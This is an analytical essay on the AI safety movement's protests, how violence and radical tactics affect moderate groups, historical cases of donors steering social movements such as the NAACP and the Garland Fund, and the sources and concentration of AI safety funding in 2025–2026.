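On 23 November, Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He wants the company to stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would end the strike if any one were met. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) describes one condition that would require Anthropic to stop developing AI altogether and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Another would only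 require it to warn its users, about 250 million people, that AI might kill everyone.

Several people joined Callender in skipping a Thanksgiving meal. He said the Anthropic employees he had spoken to were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). If Anthropic refuses, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

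The hunger strike reached its tenth day on 2 December. A single concession from Anthropic would have ended it, so the company had evidently made none that satisfied the striker. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The gap may be deliberate, since someone who expects a catastrophe can still think that a hunger strike won't prevent it or would drive away the movement's allies.

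### Looking for a flank effect

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether any of these episodes changed support for moderate AI safety groups. The polls taken around the attack on Altman's home can't show whether support changed, because they used different questions.

In March 2026, 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, according to an NBC News poll cited by Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports another poll that month, in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. A week after the attack, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly split on which party would handle AI better. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, over 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

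Opinion had turned against AI before the attack and was still hostile a month later. The May poll also found that 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 77% of Democrats. If Krishnan's accusation had persuaded Republicans that worrying about AI was extremist, fewer of them would probably have said this. But none of these polls measured opinion of PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety, and people can want AI to slow down while still thinking badly of the organisations campaigning for a slowdown.

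A better test may still be possible, similar to the Spanish survey that a riot interrupted. Any pollster who was interviewing Americans about AI on 10 April could compare answers from before and after the attack, if the survey included a question about safety groups or the policies they want.

No one has published before-and-after donation figures for AI safety groups comparable to those Haines assembled for civil rights organisations. The clearest change in funding was on the industry side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to the pro-industry network Leading the Future. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 he was withdrawing his support after intense criticism. If violence had discredited the industry's critics, it should have become easier, not harder,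 for an AI executive to fund a campaign against them. But the criticism of Brockman had its own causes, and his decision doesn't show what donors to safety groups did.

Access to legislators is just as poorly documented. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She complained to Goldman that people had "smeared" her organisation by connecting it to the attack, and she had to answer questions about Moreno-Gama when she landed. She didn't mention any member of Congress refusing to see her. One lobbying trip is weak evidence, but the attack seems to have taken up her time more than it reduced her access.

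In press coverage of the attack, some commentators connected it to the whole movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Others, such as Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguished people who want regulation or a pause from those who want to destroy technology by force.

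A third group of articles treated the attack as part of a wider public anger. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* discussed it alongside a shooting in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 shots into the home of a councillor who supported a data centre project. A note left at the door read "No Data Centers." Such coverage takes some blame off AI safety groups, but makes it harder for them to present themselves as sober experts with no part in the anger.

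### Whether radicals have made regulation look moderate

Supporters of a pause argue that calling for one makes weaker measures, such as licences for the largest models, look like a reasonable compromise. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer an example from the climate movement. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, which made it unpopular with the public, and the group said its direct action had failed. But in her organisation's view, the blockades made home insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

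Radical protest may bring less new attention to AI than Insulate Britain brought to home insulation. Few people were talking about insulation beforehand, whereas AI was already in the news every day. In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for AI development to slow down, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. Their calls came five months after the firebomb and one month after the students' occupation, but also in the same month as Jacob Coxon's public warning, when fears about lagging safety measures were growing inside the industry. Warnings from insiders explain the change better than protest does. The case that radicals helped moderates by contrast would be stronger if officials or executives had said they were dealing with moderates to avoid dealing with Stop AI.

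Even if the effect is real, it may not help the moderates whom activists have in mind. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2026) accuses Anthropic of steering politicians towards "milquetoast regulations" that would leave the world far from safe. If a hunger strike makes every smaller demand seem sensible, that includes Anthropic's preferred rules, and the company could gain more from the contrast than a group asking for a ban.

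### Whether violence has discredited all critics

Leicht's fear that extreme protesters would damage moderate groups was reasonable. Opponents reacted as he would have expected, with Krishnan blaming "doomers" in general within two days. But the accusation doesn't seem to have lasted. That September, Leslie Eastman of the site Legal Insurrection attacked a San Francisco protest as small, staged and hysterical. Welborn shared the article on Hot Air in a post that didn't mention the firebomb. PauseAI's British campaign had its surge of sign-ups that same month, so any stigma was not strong enough to keep people away.

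Part of the explanation may be that the groups had already separated. PauseAI US had broken with Stop AI's founders two years before the attack, and both groups had rules against violence in place. But the separation was far from complete. Elmore had spoken only weeks earlier at a march that Stop AI joined, and an opponent who wanted to link the two groups could have made much more of that.

The executives' own warnings probably did more to protect the movement. When Krishnan blamed people who predict disaster, some X users replied that AI company leaders had often predicted it themselves. Altman, for example, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It is harder for opponents to dismiss a fear as extremist when the industry's best-known figures share it. In this respect, going mainstream has made moderate groups less vulnerable to guilt by association.

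Weiss-Blatt's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns what causes violence, not only who gets blamed for it. Moreno-Gama did write about extinction. But Transformer points out that decades of grave warnings about the climate have not led to a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent protest matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do." The case of a single defendant who may have been psychotic can't settle whether warnings about AI lead to violence.

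The attack on Altman's home is also only a mild test of how violence could affect the movement, since it damaged a gate and killed no one. Rogers warns that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished," and a killing would stay in the news for far longer. Politicians who were willing to meet PauseAI in the week of the failed firebombing might refuse after a killing.

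## How donors change the direction of a movement

Haines found that moderate civil rights groups received more outside money as their movement grew. Extra money lets a group do more, but it can also change what the group does. Donors seldom have to give orders for this to happen, so a historian who finds no instructions in a foundation's files may wrongly conclude that the money had no effect.

### How money steers without orders

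The simplest way for a donor to change a movement is to choose which groups grow. Suppose a movement consists of ten groups that each spend $100,000 a year, two of them on research and eight on protest. A foundation that likes research gives each research group another $400,000. Research rises from 20% of the movement's spending to 56%, although no group has changed its plans.

Foundations can change what they fund quickly. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of the Ford Foundation's spending on domestic programmes, according to Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement*. Foundations also tend to have similar preferences. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*, the historian Maribel Morey said that their leaders have often benefited from the existing order, and so want "to create change, but maybe not disturb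 things so much." *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) found that grants to the American environmental movement from 1961 to 2000 favoured older groups and those that avoided protest.

Many foundations require applicants to be registered charities, which rules out a lot of grassroots organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink*. Groups that qualify usually have to report what they achieved. A research group can list its papers and briefings to officials, but a group that spent the year building trust among neighbours has little to report, so it may promise to hold briefings the next year. Donors can avoid this pressure by funding a group's general costs instead of a particular project. ICNC's *Dollars and Dissent* (2022) lists this choice among the common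 tensions in funding movements.

American tax law adds further limits. Donors can deduct gifts to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but these charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. Social justice groups have mostly used this legal form since the late 1970s because it gives them access to foundation grants, according to *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* (2007) by INCITE!, an organisation of feminists of colour. A group that believes its cause needs a new law therefore has a financial reason to publish research or bring lawsuits instead of lobbying. Tax concerns also led Thurgood Marshall to set up the NAACP's legal arm, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, as a separate legal body in 1940, as the political scientist Megan Ming Francis notes in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019).

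Applicants also learn what a donor likes and tailor their proposals to it without being asked. This leaves almost no trace, because they never write the proposals they would otherwise have sent.

Paid staff give a group another reason for caution, since their salaries may depend on the next grant. Career lobbyists also need officials to return their calls, so they risk more from a failed blockade than volunteers who have other jobs. The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg studied professionalisation, the replacement of volunteers by paid staff with formal roles, in American abortion-rights organisations. According to *Organizational Issues*, she found that professionalisation moved groups towards more conventional tactics. But it also helped them survive bad years and form coalitions, which volunteers had found harder.

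### Whether movements need outside money

These pressures are easier to accept if a movement could not exist without donors. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) argued that sociologists had paid too much attention to people's grievances. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement, and argued that a movement grows when somebody brings together the money, labour and organisation it needs. Sociologists call this approach resource mobilisation theory.

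The theory also suggests how a movement can get work done even though one more protester changes almost nothing. Professional organisations pay people to do the work, and can raise the money from what McCarthy and Zald call conscience constituents, supporters who won't benefit directly if the cause succeeds. White northerners who gave to southern civil rights groups are an example. The theory predicts that a society will have more movement organisations as it grows wealthier, because people will have more money to spare. It also predicts that many poor people will have no organisation until someone better off pays for one.

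McCarthy and Zald's evidence includes the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. A bill was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that older people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO then organised them. Older people did need help with medical costs, but the professionals who organised them already had a bill they wanted to pass. The example is weaker evidence about wealthy patrons, because the union federation provided the money.

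McCarthy and Zald also assumed that an organisation behaves as though survival were its main goal. If so, a group that depends on conscience constituents for money has to keep them happy, even when the people it speaks for want something else.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward were even more pessimistic in *Poor People's Movements*, published the same year. They argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as strikes and riots, when a crisis or a shift in voting has divided the powerful. In their view, organisations then tame the protest, so a movement loses influence as its organisations grow. Sociologists argued about this through the 1980s. *Organizational Issues* sums up the debate with a compromise view that organisations do tame protest but sometimes help people win.

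Both theories can be partly right, because McCarthy and Zald explain how much organised activity a movement produces, while Piven and Cloward explain how much the authorities concede. A movement could double its budget and lose its power to disrupt in the same year. In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) kept the emphasis on organisation but questioned how well McCarthy and Zald's theory explained the movements of the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that a movement's potential depended mostly on how well its own people were organised.

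### Foundation grants and the Black movement

In 1986, Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested these ideas on the American Black movement by combining newspaper reports of protests with data on outside funding. The protests came before the money, which left the question of whether donors then tamed the movement. If they did, the money should have gone mainly to moderates and made the movement less militant.

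Outside donors gave mostly to moderate groups, particularly after the mid-1960s, and favoured professional organisations such as the Legal Defense Fund over grassroots ones. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that this funding had steered the movement's organisations in a moderate direction, but they found little evidence that donors controlled the movement as a whole. Some donors knowingly funded militant groups, apparently to support them. The money also didn't seem to distract activists from the more militant "black power" agenda.

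The timing suggests that donors mainly helped professionals consolidate gains that protesters had won. Funding did not decline until after 1973, years after Congress passed the two main civil rights laws. When an employer or a county registrar ignores a new law, someone has to take them to court, and lawyers can do that better than protesters. But funding declined once disruption had died down, so the moderate groups may have owed some of their income to the protests they avoided.

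A longer study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli covers 1953 to 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes their conclusion that foundation support is "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest, but describes some exceptions. In 1953 the Field Foundation began supporting the NAACP, and two other foundations began funding voter education through the Highlander Center in Tennessee, which trained organisers. Rosa Parks attended a Highlander workshop in the summer of 1955, a few months before her arrest set off the Montgomery bus boycott. The boycott can't be credited to a foundation, but a small early grant can matter more than its share of total funding suggests. Dobson calls the few foundations that supported civil rights leaders "courageous and ingenious," and their support modest but useful.

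Other writers think donors have more control. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used its grants to tame CORE and shift its focus from black power to black capitalism. His account does not necessarily contradict Jenkins and Eckert, since a donor can redirect one organisation without redirecting the wider movement.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Francis, who proposed the idea of movement capture, studied an organisation whose main issue changed after it received a grant. She expects capture mostly when an organisation has few donors to choose from and is either young or short of money.

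In the 1920s the NAACP had ambitious plans but little money. In 1916 it had begun the largest campaign in history against lynching and mob violence. It investigated killings, published pamphlets and persuaded Presidents Wilson and Harding to condemn lynching. An anti-lynching bill passed the House by about two to one in 1922 but failed in the Senate. The next year, in *Moore v. Dempsey*, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of twelve black men from Arkansas whose trial a mob had dominated. The NAACP wanted a legal defence fund of at least $25,000 to bring more cases, but by 1924 it had raised $1,068.

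Before the American Fund for Public Service appeared in 1922, the NAACP had never had support from a foundation or from any donor able to give $1,000. Most people called it the Garland Fund, after Charles Garland, a young radical who had refused an inheritance of about a million dollars until Roger Baldwin, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to give it away instead. Garland told the fund's directors not to use their grants to control anyone's policy. Their first two grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill.

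In 1924 Baldwin asked James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP and was the fund's only black director, how the fund could best help black Americans. Johnson put the campaign against lynching first, followed by a legal defence fund for cases like *Moore*, help for black workers and farmers, and lastly equal money for black schools. The other directors cared most about labour and education, and Francis thinks Johnson mentioned schools partly to please them.

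The fund abandoned Garland's policy in May 1929, when its directors agreed to stop taking applications and to fund only projects that they or their committees sponsored. The treasurer, Morris Ernst, had complained that hardly any project excited the directors. That October, a committee consisting of Johnson, Ernst and a third director proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for a campaign over schools, voting, railways and juries. They set aside $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in the budget.

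The directors wanted a stronger connection to labour, so Johnson asked his NAACP colleague Walter White what the organisation was doing for black workers. White replied in January 1930, putting racial violence first and leaving out education. Ernst then asked for a cheaper, $100,000 plan, and in March he scolded White for being slow to send the figures. Johnson advised White to find out what Ernst had in mind. White wrote to Ernst that if Ernst would explain himself, "I will give you what you want." Two weeks later White sent a draft, adding, "I have no pride of authorship."

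The final plan would pay for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway carriages, juries and housing, but it contained no campaign against racial violence. The directors approved it six to five. The joint committee that oversaw the grant had three members from the fund and two from the NAACP.

The Depression then wiped out much of the fund's wealth. By 1933 it could promise only $10,000, and perhaps another $10,000 later, for cases about education and transport. White protested that this focus abandoned issues the NAACP cared about. In 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, decided that $10,000 was too little for two national campaigns and chose education. His campaign led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional.

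### Whether the donor caused the turn to education

The best evidence for capture comes from the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings between 1911 and 1940, which Francis read and sorted by subject. Every year until 1931, the board gave more attention to racial violence than to labour, education or voting. Education then became much more prominent. The timing fits her argument, since the fund changed its rules in 1929 and approved its plan in 1930, before the board's attention shifted. The minutes were also internal records, so the directors had little reason to write them for a donor's benefit.

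The letters are weaker evidence. They show that White resented Ernst's demands and tried to write what Ernst wanted. But the quarrel of March 1930 was about costs and details, and Ernst never asks for a focus on schools in the passages Francis quotes. The resulting plan still had four parts. In his summary of it that June, Johnson recommended starting with unequal school funding, and Houston, who worked for the NAACP, later dropped transport. Francis thinks Johnson had little freedom to disagree with the white directors, but a sceptic could reply that Johnson, the NAACP's own leader, helped design the grant.

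The NAACP also had its own reasons to change course. The Senate had blocked its bill, and lynchings had fallen from 57 in 1922 to 10 in 1929, by the Tuskegee Institute's count. Many historians trace the education campaign to W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine and published studies of unequal school spending in the South. Francis answers that Du Bois championed many causes, was losing influence, and complained in 1930 that the plan had cut out his magazine. Du Bois's studies also don't show that the NAACP chose education independently, because the Garland Fund had paid $5,000 for them. When the fund drew up its plan, the NAACP's great Supreme Court victory was in a case about mob violence, and it would not win there on education for several more years.

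Some scholars explain changes like this one as organisational maintenance, meaning that a group short of money moves to an issue that donors will fund. Francis accepts this as part of the explanation, but objects that it treats the NAACP's leaders as willing partners and ignores how much less power a black organisation with no other large donor had than the donor's mostly white board. The two explanations overlap, because a leader who drops her first priority to keep her organisation going has both made a strategic choice and lost control of the agenda.

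Most people would call *Brown* a triumph, and Francis believes it would never have happened without the fund's money. She objects to the fund choosing the NAACP's goal, even if it chose well. The loss she has in mind is the campaign against lynching, which shrank. The NAACP kept lobbying Congress for a law during the 1930s, but the education cases took up most of its resources. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. A well-funded campaign might have won sooner, though no donor was offering to pay for one.

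The education campaign also continued after the Garland Fund closed in 1941, thirteen years before *Brown*. The fund had paid far less than the $100,000 it first promised. The NAACP's leaders may have come to believe in the campaign, and may also have found it hard to leave once they had hired the lawyers and won the early cases. There is good evidence that the fund's preferences removed racial violence from the plan, and weaker evidence that they put schools at the centre of it.

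One organisation's experience can't show how common capture is. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Philanthropy Diverts Social Movements*, Francis said foundations had sometimes helped civil rights activists but had often co-opted their agenda. The interviewer also discussed Erica Kohl-Arenas's finding that dependence on foundations limited what California's farm worker movement could do. Researchers who look for conflicts between donors and activists will find cases like these more often than grants that caused no trouble.

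### Telling channelling, capture and agreement apart

The civil rights studies suggest five questions that can help to distinguish a donor's influence from ordinary agreement in any movement.

| Question | Channelling | Capture | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the group want before the grant? | Much the same as now, but groups the donor likes have grown faster than others | Something else, according to its minutes, budgets or private letters | The same work |
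| Who designed the work? | The group, within the donor's general rules | The donor, or the group following the donor's wishes | The group |
| What happened to work the donor disliked? | Other groups still do it, with less money | The group cut it back, though its leaders still thought it important | The group continued it, or dropped it for reasons that came before the grant |
| Could the group have refused? | Yes, but it would have stayed small | Only by risking its survival or its main plans | Yes, because members or other donors could have replaced the money |
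| What happens when the money stops? | The favoured groups shrink | The old priority returns, unless the group has built itself around the new one | The group keeps the same priority on a smaller budget |

The first question matters most, and answering it requires records from before the money arrived, because people who changed direction to please a donor may later remember the new goal as their own. Answers to the last question are the easiest to misread. The NAACP continued its education campaign without the Garland Fund, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because an organisation full of education lawyers would probably have continued it anyway.

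The answers can also differ within one movement. The Black movement of the 1960s mostly fits channelling, because donors enlarged the moderate groups without controlling the rest. The NAACP around 1930 fits capture on the first four questions, though Johnson's double role leaves some doubt about the second. If Allen is right about CORE, donors captured that group but only channelled the rest of the movement.

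A group's ability to refuse funding can change over time. When the Ford Foundation withdrew a grant it had offered to INCITE!, members quickly raised the same amount through house parties, phone calls and T-shirt sales. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, argues that civil rights leaders learned to take money while pursuing their own priorities, and to turn it down once their organisations were strong enough. *What is to be Done?* argues that dependence on philanthropy did not destroy the movement, partly because critics pointed out the problem and people worked to solve it.

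Agreement is the hardest of the three to prove in a field that has had the same large donor for many years. The donor may have paid for the training, first jobs and promotions of the people who now share its views. Those people can be entirely sincere, and there may be no earlier records to compare their views with.

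## Who pays for AI safety and what the money depends on

AI safety has relied on one large donor since 2015. New donors are now arriving, so the field may soon depend much less on that donor. But a growing share of the new money comes from stock in AI companies, so people who want to slow the industry down may come to depend on the wealth it creates.

### How the giving grew

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it began funding AI safety, the field was short of people and had no clear strategy. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it mostly paid for training and new research centres, and left them free to try different approaches.

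In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students were running as a side project at Stanford. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Now called MATS, it takes around 100 people at a time and turns away more than nine in ten applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of former fellows work full-time in AI safety or security, some of them at the biggest AI companies and in government institutes.

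Giving rose steeply after 2024. Coefficient's grants for technical safety research grew from $46 million that year to $157 million in 2025. Better AI models had made experiments more useful, and researchers were now held back more by a lack of money and colleagues than by a lack of ideas. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure.

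### How much comes from one donor

The table covers eleven funders. The 2025 figures are approximate, and the 2026 figures are estimates, some of them little better than guesses.

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Facebook fortune, plus other donors | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
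| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, Skype co-founder and early Anthropic investor | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Investments, including an early one in Anthropic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Six smaller funders | Mixed | $29 million | $50 million |
| Total | | $554 million | $1,780 million |

On these figures, total funding more than triples from 2025 to 2026, while Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 56%. Funding is still very concentrated. By comparison, the MacArthur Foundation supplied only about a third of private funding for nuclear security, and that field struggled to replace it. Without Coefficient, AI safety would have had $154 million in 2025 and would have $780 million in 2026, more than all eleven funders gave in 2025.

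The largest number in the table is also one of the least certain. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. About half of that is going to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. AI safety could therefore receive $1 billion only if Coefficient spent almost nothing on its remaining causes, which include farm animals, pandemics and housing. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping start organisations that could use more money later.

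It is easy to check how much this matters, by holding the other ten funders at $780 million.

| Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2026 | Total from all eleven | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million (no change) | $1.18 billion | 34% |
| $700 million | $1.48 billion | 47% |
| $1 billion | $1.78 billion | 56% |

In each case the total at least doubles and Coefficient's share falls, so the direction of change is more reliable than the amounts.

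Other entries have problems too. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion to four broad causes, and nobody outside it knows how much of that will count as AI safety. The 2025 figure for Coefficient leaves out grants it did not publish. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, though the amount is probably small compared with the totals. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. The table also leaves out governments, small donors and the AI companies' own safety teams.

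### What the money pays for

Nobody seems to have broken down the whole field's spending by purpose, but several large sums give a sense of the proportions. Spending on technical research is the best documented. If Coefficient's two published figures for 2025 cover the same grants, about 39% of its AI safety money went to technical research. One grant, to the non-profit Redwood Research, was worth $36.6 million.

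Field-building means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety. Kairos, a non-profit that Agustín Covarrubias helps run, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million for this, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of forum posts. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has promised $10 million for news coverage of AI by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Safety groups and individual donors had put $48 million into elections by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

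| Use | Example | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Coefficient's grants | $157 million | 2025 |
| Field-building | Kairos | $50 million | Announced September 2026 |
| Elections | Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | 2026 election cycle, to October |
| Policy and public education | Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | February to July 2026 |
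| Communications | Tarbell's fund for journalism | $10 million | To the end of 2027 |
| Grassroots organising | PauseAI | Under $600,000 | Three years from 2023 |

The rows cover different periods, so adding them up would be meaningless. The periods are similar enough for a rough ranking of most of the uses, and PauseAI would come last after any adjustment.

### Why grassroots groups get so little

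The $600,000 for PauseAI's international organisation, which excludes PauseAI US, had to cover more than fifteen countries. It comes to about $200,000 a year, or roughly one dollar for every $2,800 that the eleven funders gave in 2025. Even if all grassroots groups together had raised twenty times as much as PauseAI, they would have had less than 1% of what those funders gave.

Earlier in 2026, PauseAI warned that its money would last only until October. It held its largest rally in late November, so it either found new donors or relied on volunteers.

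*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Vael Gates, 2026) surveyed the groups that month and called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety. Gates, who founded one such group, Humans in Control, thinks a constant shortage of money makes organisers too timid to act when they have the chance. The groups wrote most of their own entries, so the survey is more an appeal for support than an independent assessment. Still, the funding gap is so wide that there would be one even if the groups had exaggerated a good deal.

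Legal limits explain little of it. Tax rules allow charities to hold marches and teach people about AI. Gates also found a shortage of money for 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. The safety donors who provided $48 million for elections were clearly willing to give without a deduction.

Doubts about effectiveness, such as Leicht's argument that a mass movement would drift away from AI safety, are more convincing. PauseAI's organisers say they also meet people in the field who think public opinion has little influence on decisions about advanced AI, or that nobody could build a strong enough movement in time. A donor who believes any of this will prefer to fund another research group, even if she wants a pause.

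Coefficient's work on housing suggests that these doubts about organising are specific to AI. It was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more homes. Coefficient says there were almost no organisers on the issue when it made its first small grants, and it now counts new housing laws in New York and California among its biggest successes. Housing campaigners, however, could ask for changes that a single state or city had the power to make.

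Practical obstacles widen the gap. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, and Berger says his staff's time is scarce. Checking a small protest group can take as long as checking an institute that wants a hundred times as much money. A foundation that needs to give away hundreds of millions of dollars will tend to choose the institute.

All this results in channelling, even if the donors' doubts are sincere. Some donors with money in AI companies may avoid groups that want to stop those companies in order to protect their investments. But Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and his priorities as a donor include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

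Doubts about effectiveness are therefore the best explanation for now, and staff time is a clearly weaker one. PauseAI recruited far more people in the autumn of 2026 than ever before. That may soon test this explanation, because it ought to change the mind of a donor whose only objection was that nobody would join. Gates wrote only two months after the September surge, and foundations often take longer than that to approve a grant. If the money still hasn't come by the end of 2027, the cynical explanation will deserve more weight.

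### Fortunes made from AI

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the promised shares at $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) explained in October that shareholders would still have to approve the fund after the IPO.

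The OpenAI Foundation already exists. It appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. That stake and the two Anthropic pledges total $317 billion, more than 570 times what the eleven funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

Anthropic's employees are another source of donations. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the company offered to match early hires' donations three to one, and about half the staff now take part in donation matching. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

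Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's founders have been interested in charity broadly since before the company existed, and its staff hear from organisations working on causes from malaria to animal welfare. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company, and has suggested that the new fund might help people whose jobs are affected by AI. The fund's shares also can't be used for lobbying or political giving, so they can't support some of the work advocacy groups do.

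Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion. Giving just 5% of that to AI safety, or $1.85 billion, would double the field's expected income for 2026.

Pledges are less certain than grants because their value changes with the share price, and nobody has published a timetable for the founders' giving. Gamboa notes that critics see such promises as a way to win goodwill while the public is worried about AI. A company gets that goodwill when it announces a pledge, even if charities receive the money later.

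Existing donors' wealth may depend on AI more than it appears to. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, one of the six smaller funders, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now spends heavily on building AI. In 2025, Coefficient also raised over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the year before. It hopes for much more from people in the AI industry, so the field is becoming more dependent on that industry and less on Moskovitz and Tuna.

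If governments halted the development of advanced AI, shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably fall a long way, and so would the value of what shareholders have promised to charity. Groups campaigning for a pause, such as PauseAI, are in effect asking some of the movement's richest potential donors to support a policy that would make them much poorer. That is a lot to ask, though the donors may agree, since the shares are of little use to someone who expects a catastrophe.

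### If AI companies lost 80% of their value

AI safety has lost a donor to a crash before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave money to AI safety, and in 2022 he and his colleagues invested $580 million in Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt that November, and his grants stopped.

In October 2026 Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them asked Anthropic's model Claude, got an answer of 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher.

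An 80% fall would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to $22 billion, the planned fund from $75 billion to $15 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake from $130 billion to $26 billion. Together they would still be worth $63 billion, far more than anyone had set aside for AI safety in 2025.

The effect on grants that organisations already rely on is harder to predict, because it depends on how much of the donors' wealth is in AI, which they don't publish. The next table starts from the estimated $1.78 billion for 2026 and assumes that each funder cuts its giving in proportion to its losses.

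| Wealth that falls by 80% | Giving lost | Giving left |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation's | $200 million | $1.58 billion |
| Also all of Macroscopic's and Tallinn's | $304 million | $1.48 billion |
| Also half of the wealth behind Coefficient and Longview | $844 million | $0.94 billion |
| All the wealth behind all eleven funders | $1.42 billion | $0.36 billion |

The field ends up with less money than it had in 2025 only in the last row. A crash would therefore do most harm to organisations that had grown quickly since then. Suppose a research institute has 20 staff in 2025, hires another 60 with the new money, and loses half its income in 2028. It can still afford 40 people, twice as many as in 2025, but it has to cut 40 jobs, and the staff with the best offers from AI companies will probably leave first.

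Donors can reduce the effect of bad years. A foundation can spend more of its capital in those years, and a group that already holds three years of grant money has time to look for other support. Shareholders can also sell early and move the money into safer assets, though most of Anthropic's staff can't do so yet.

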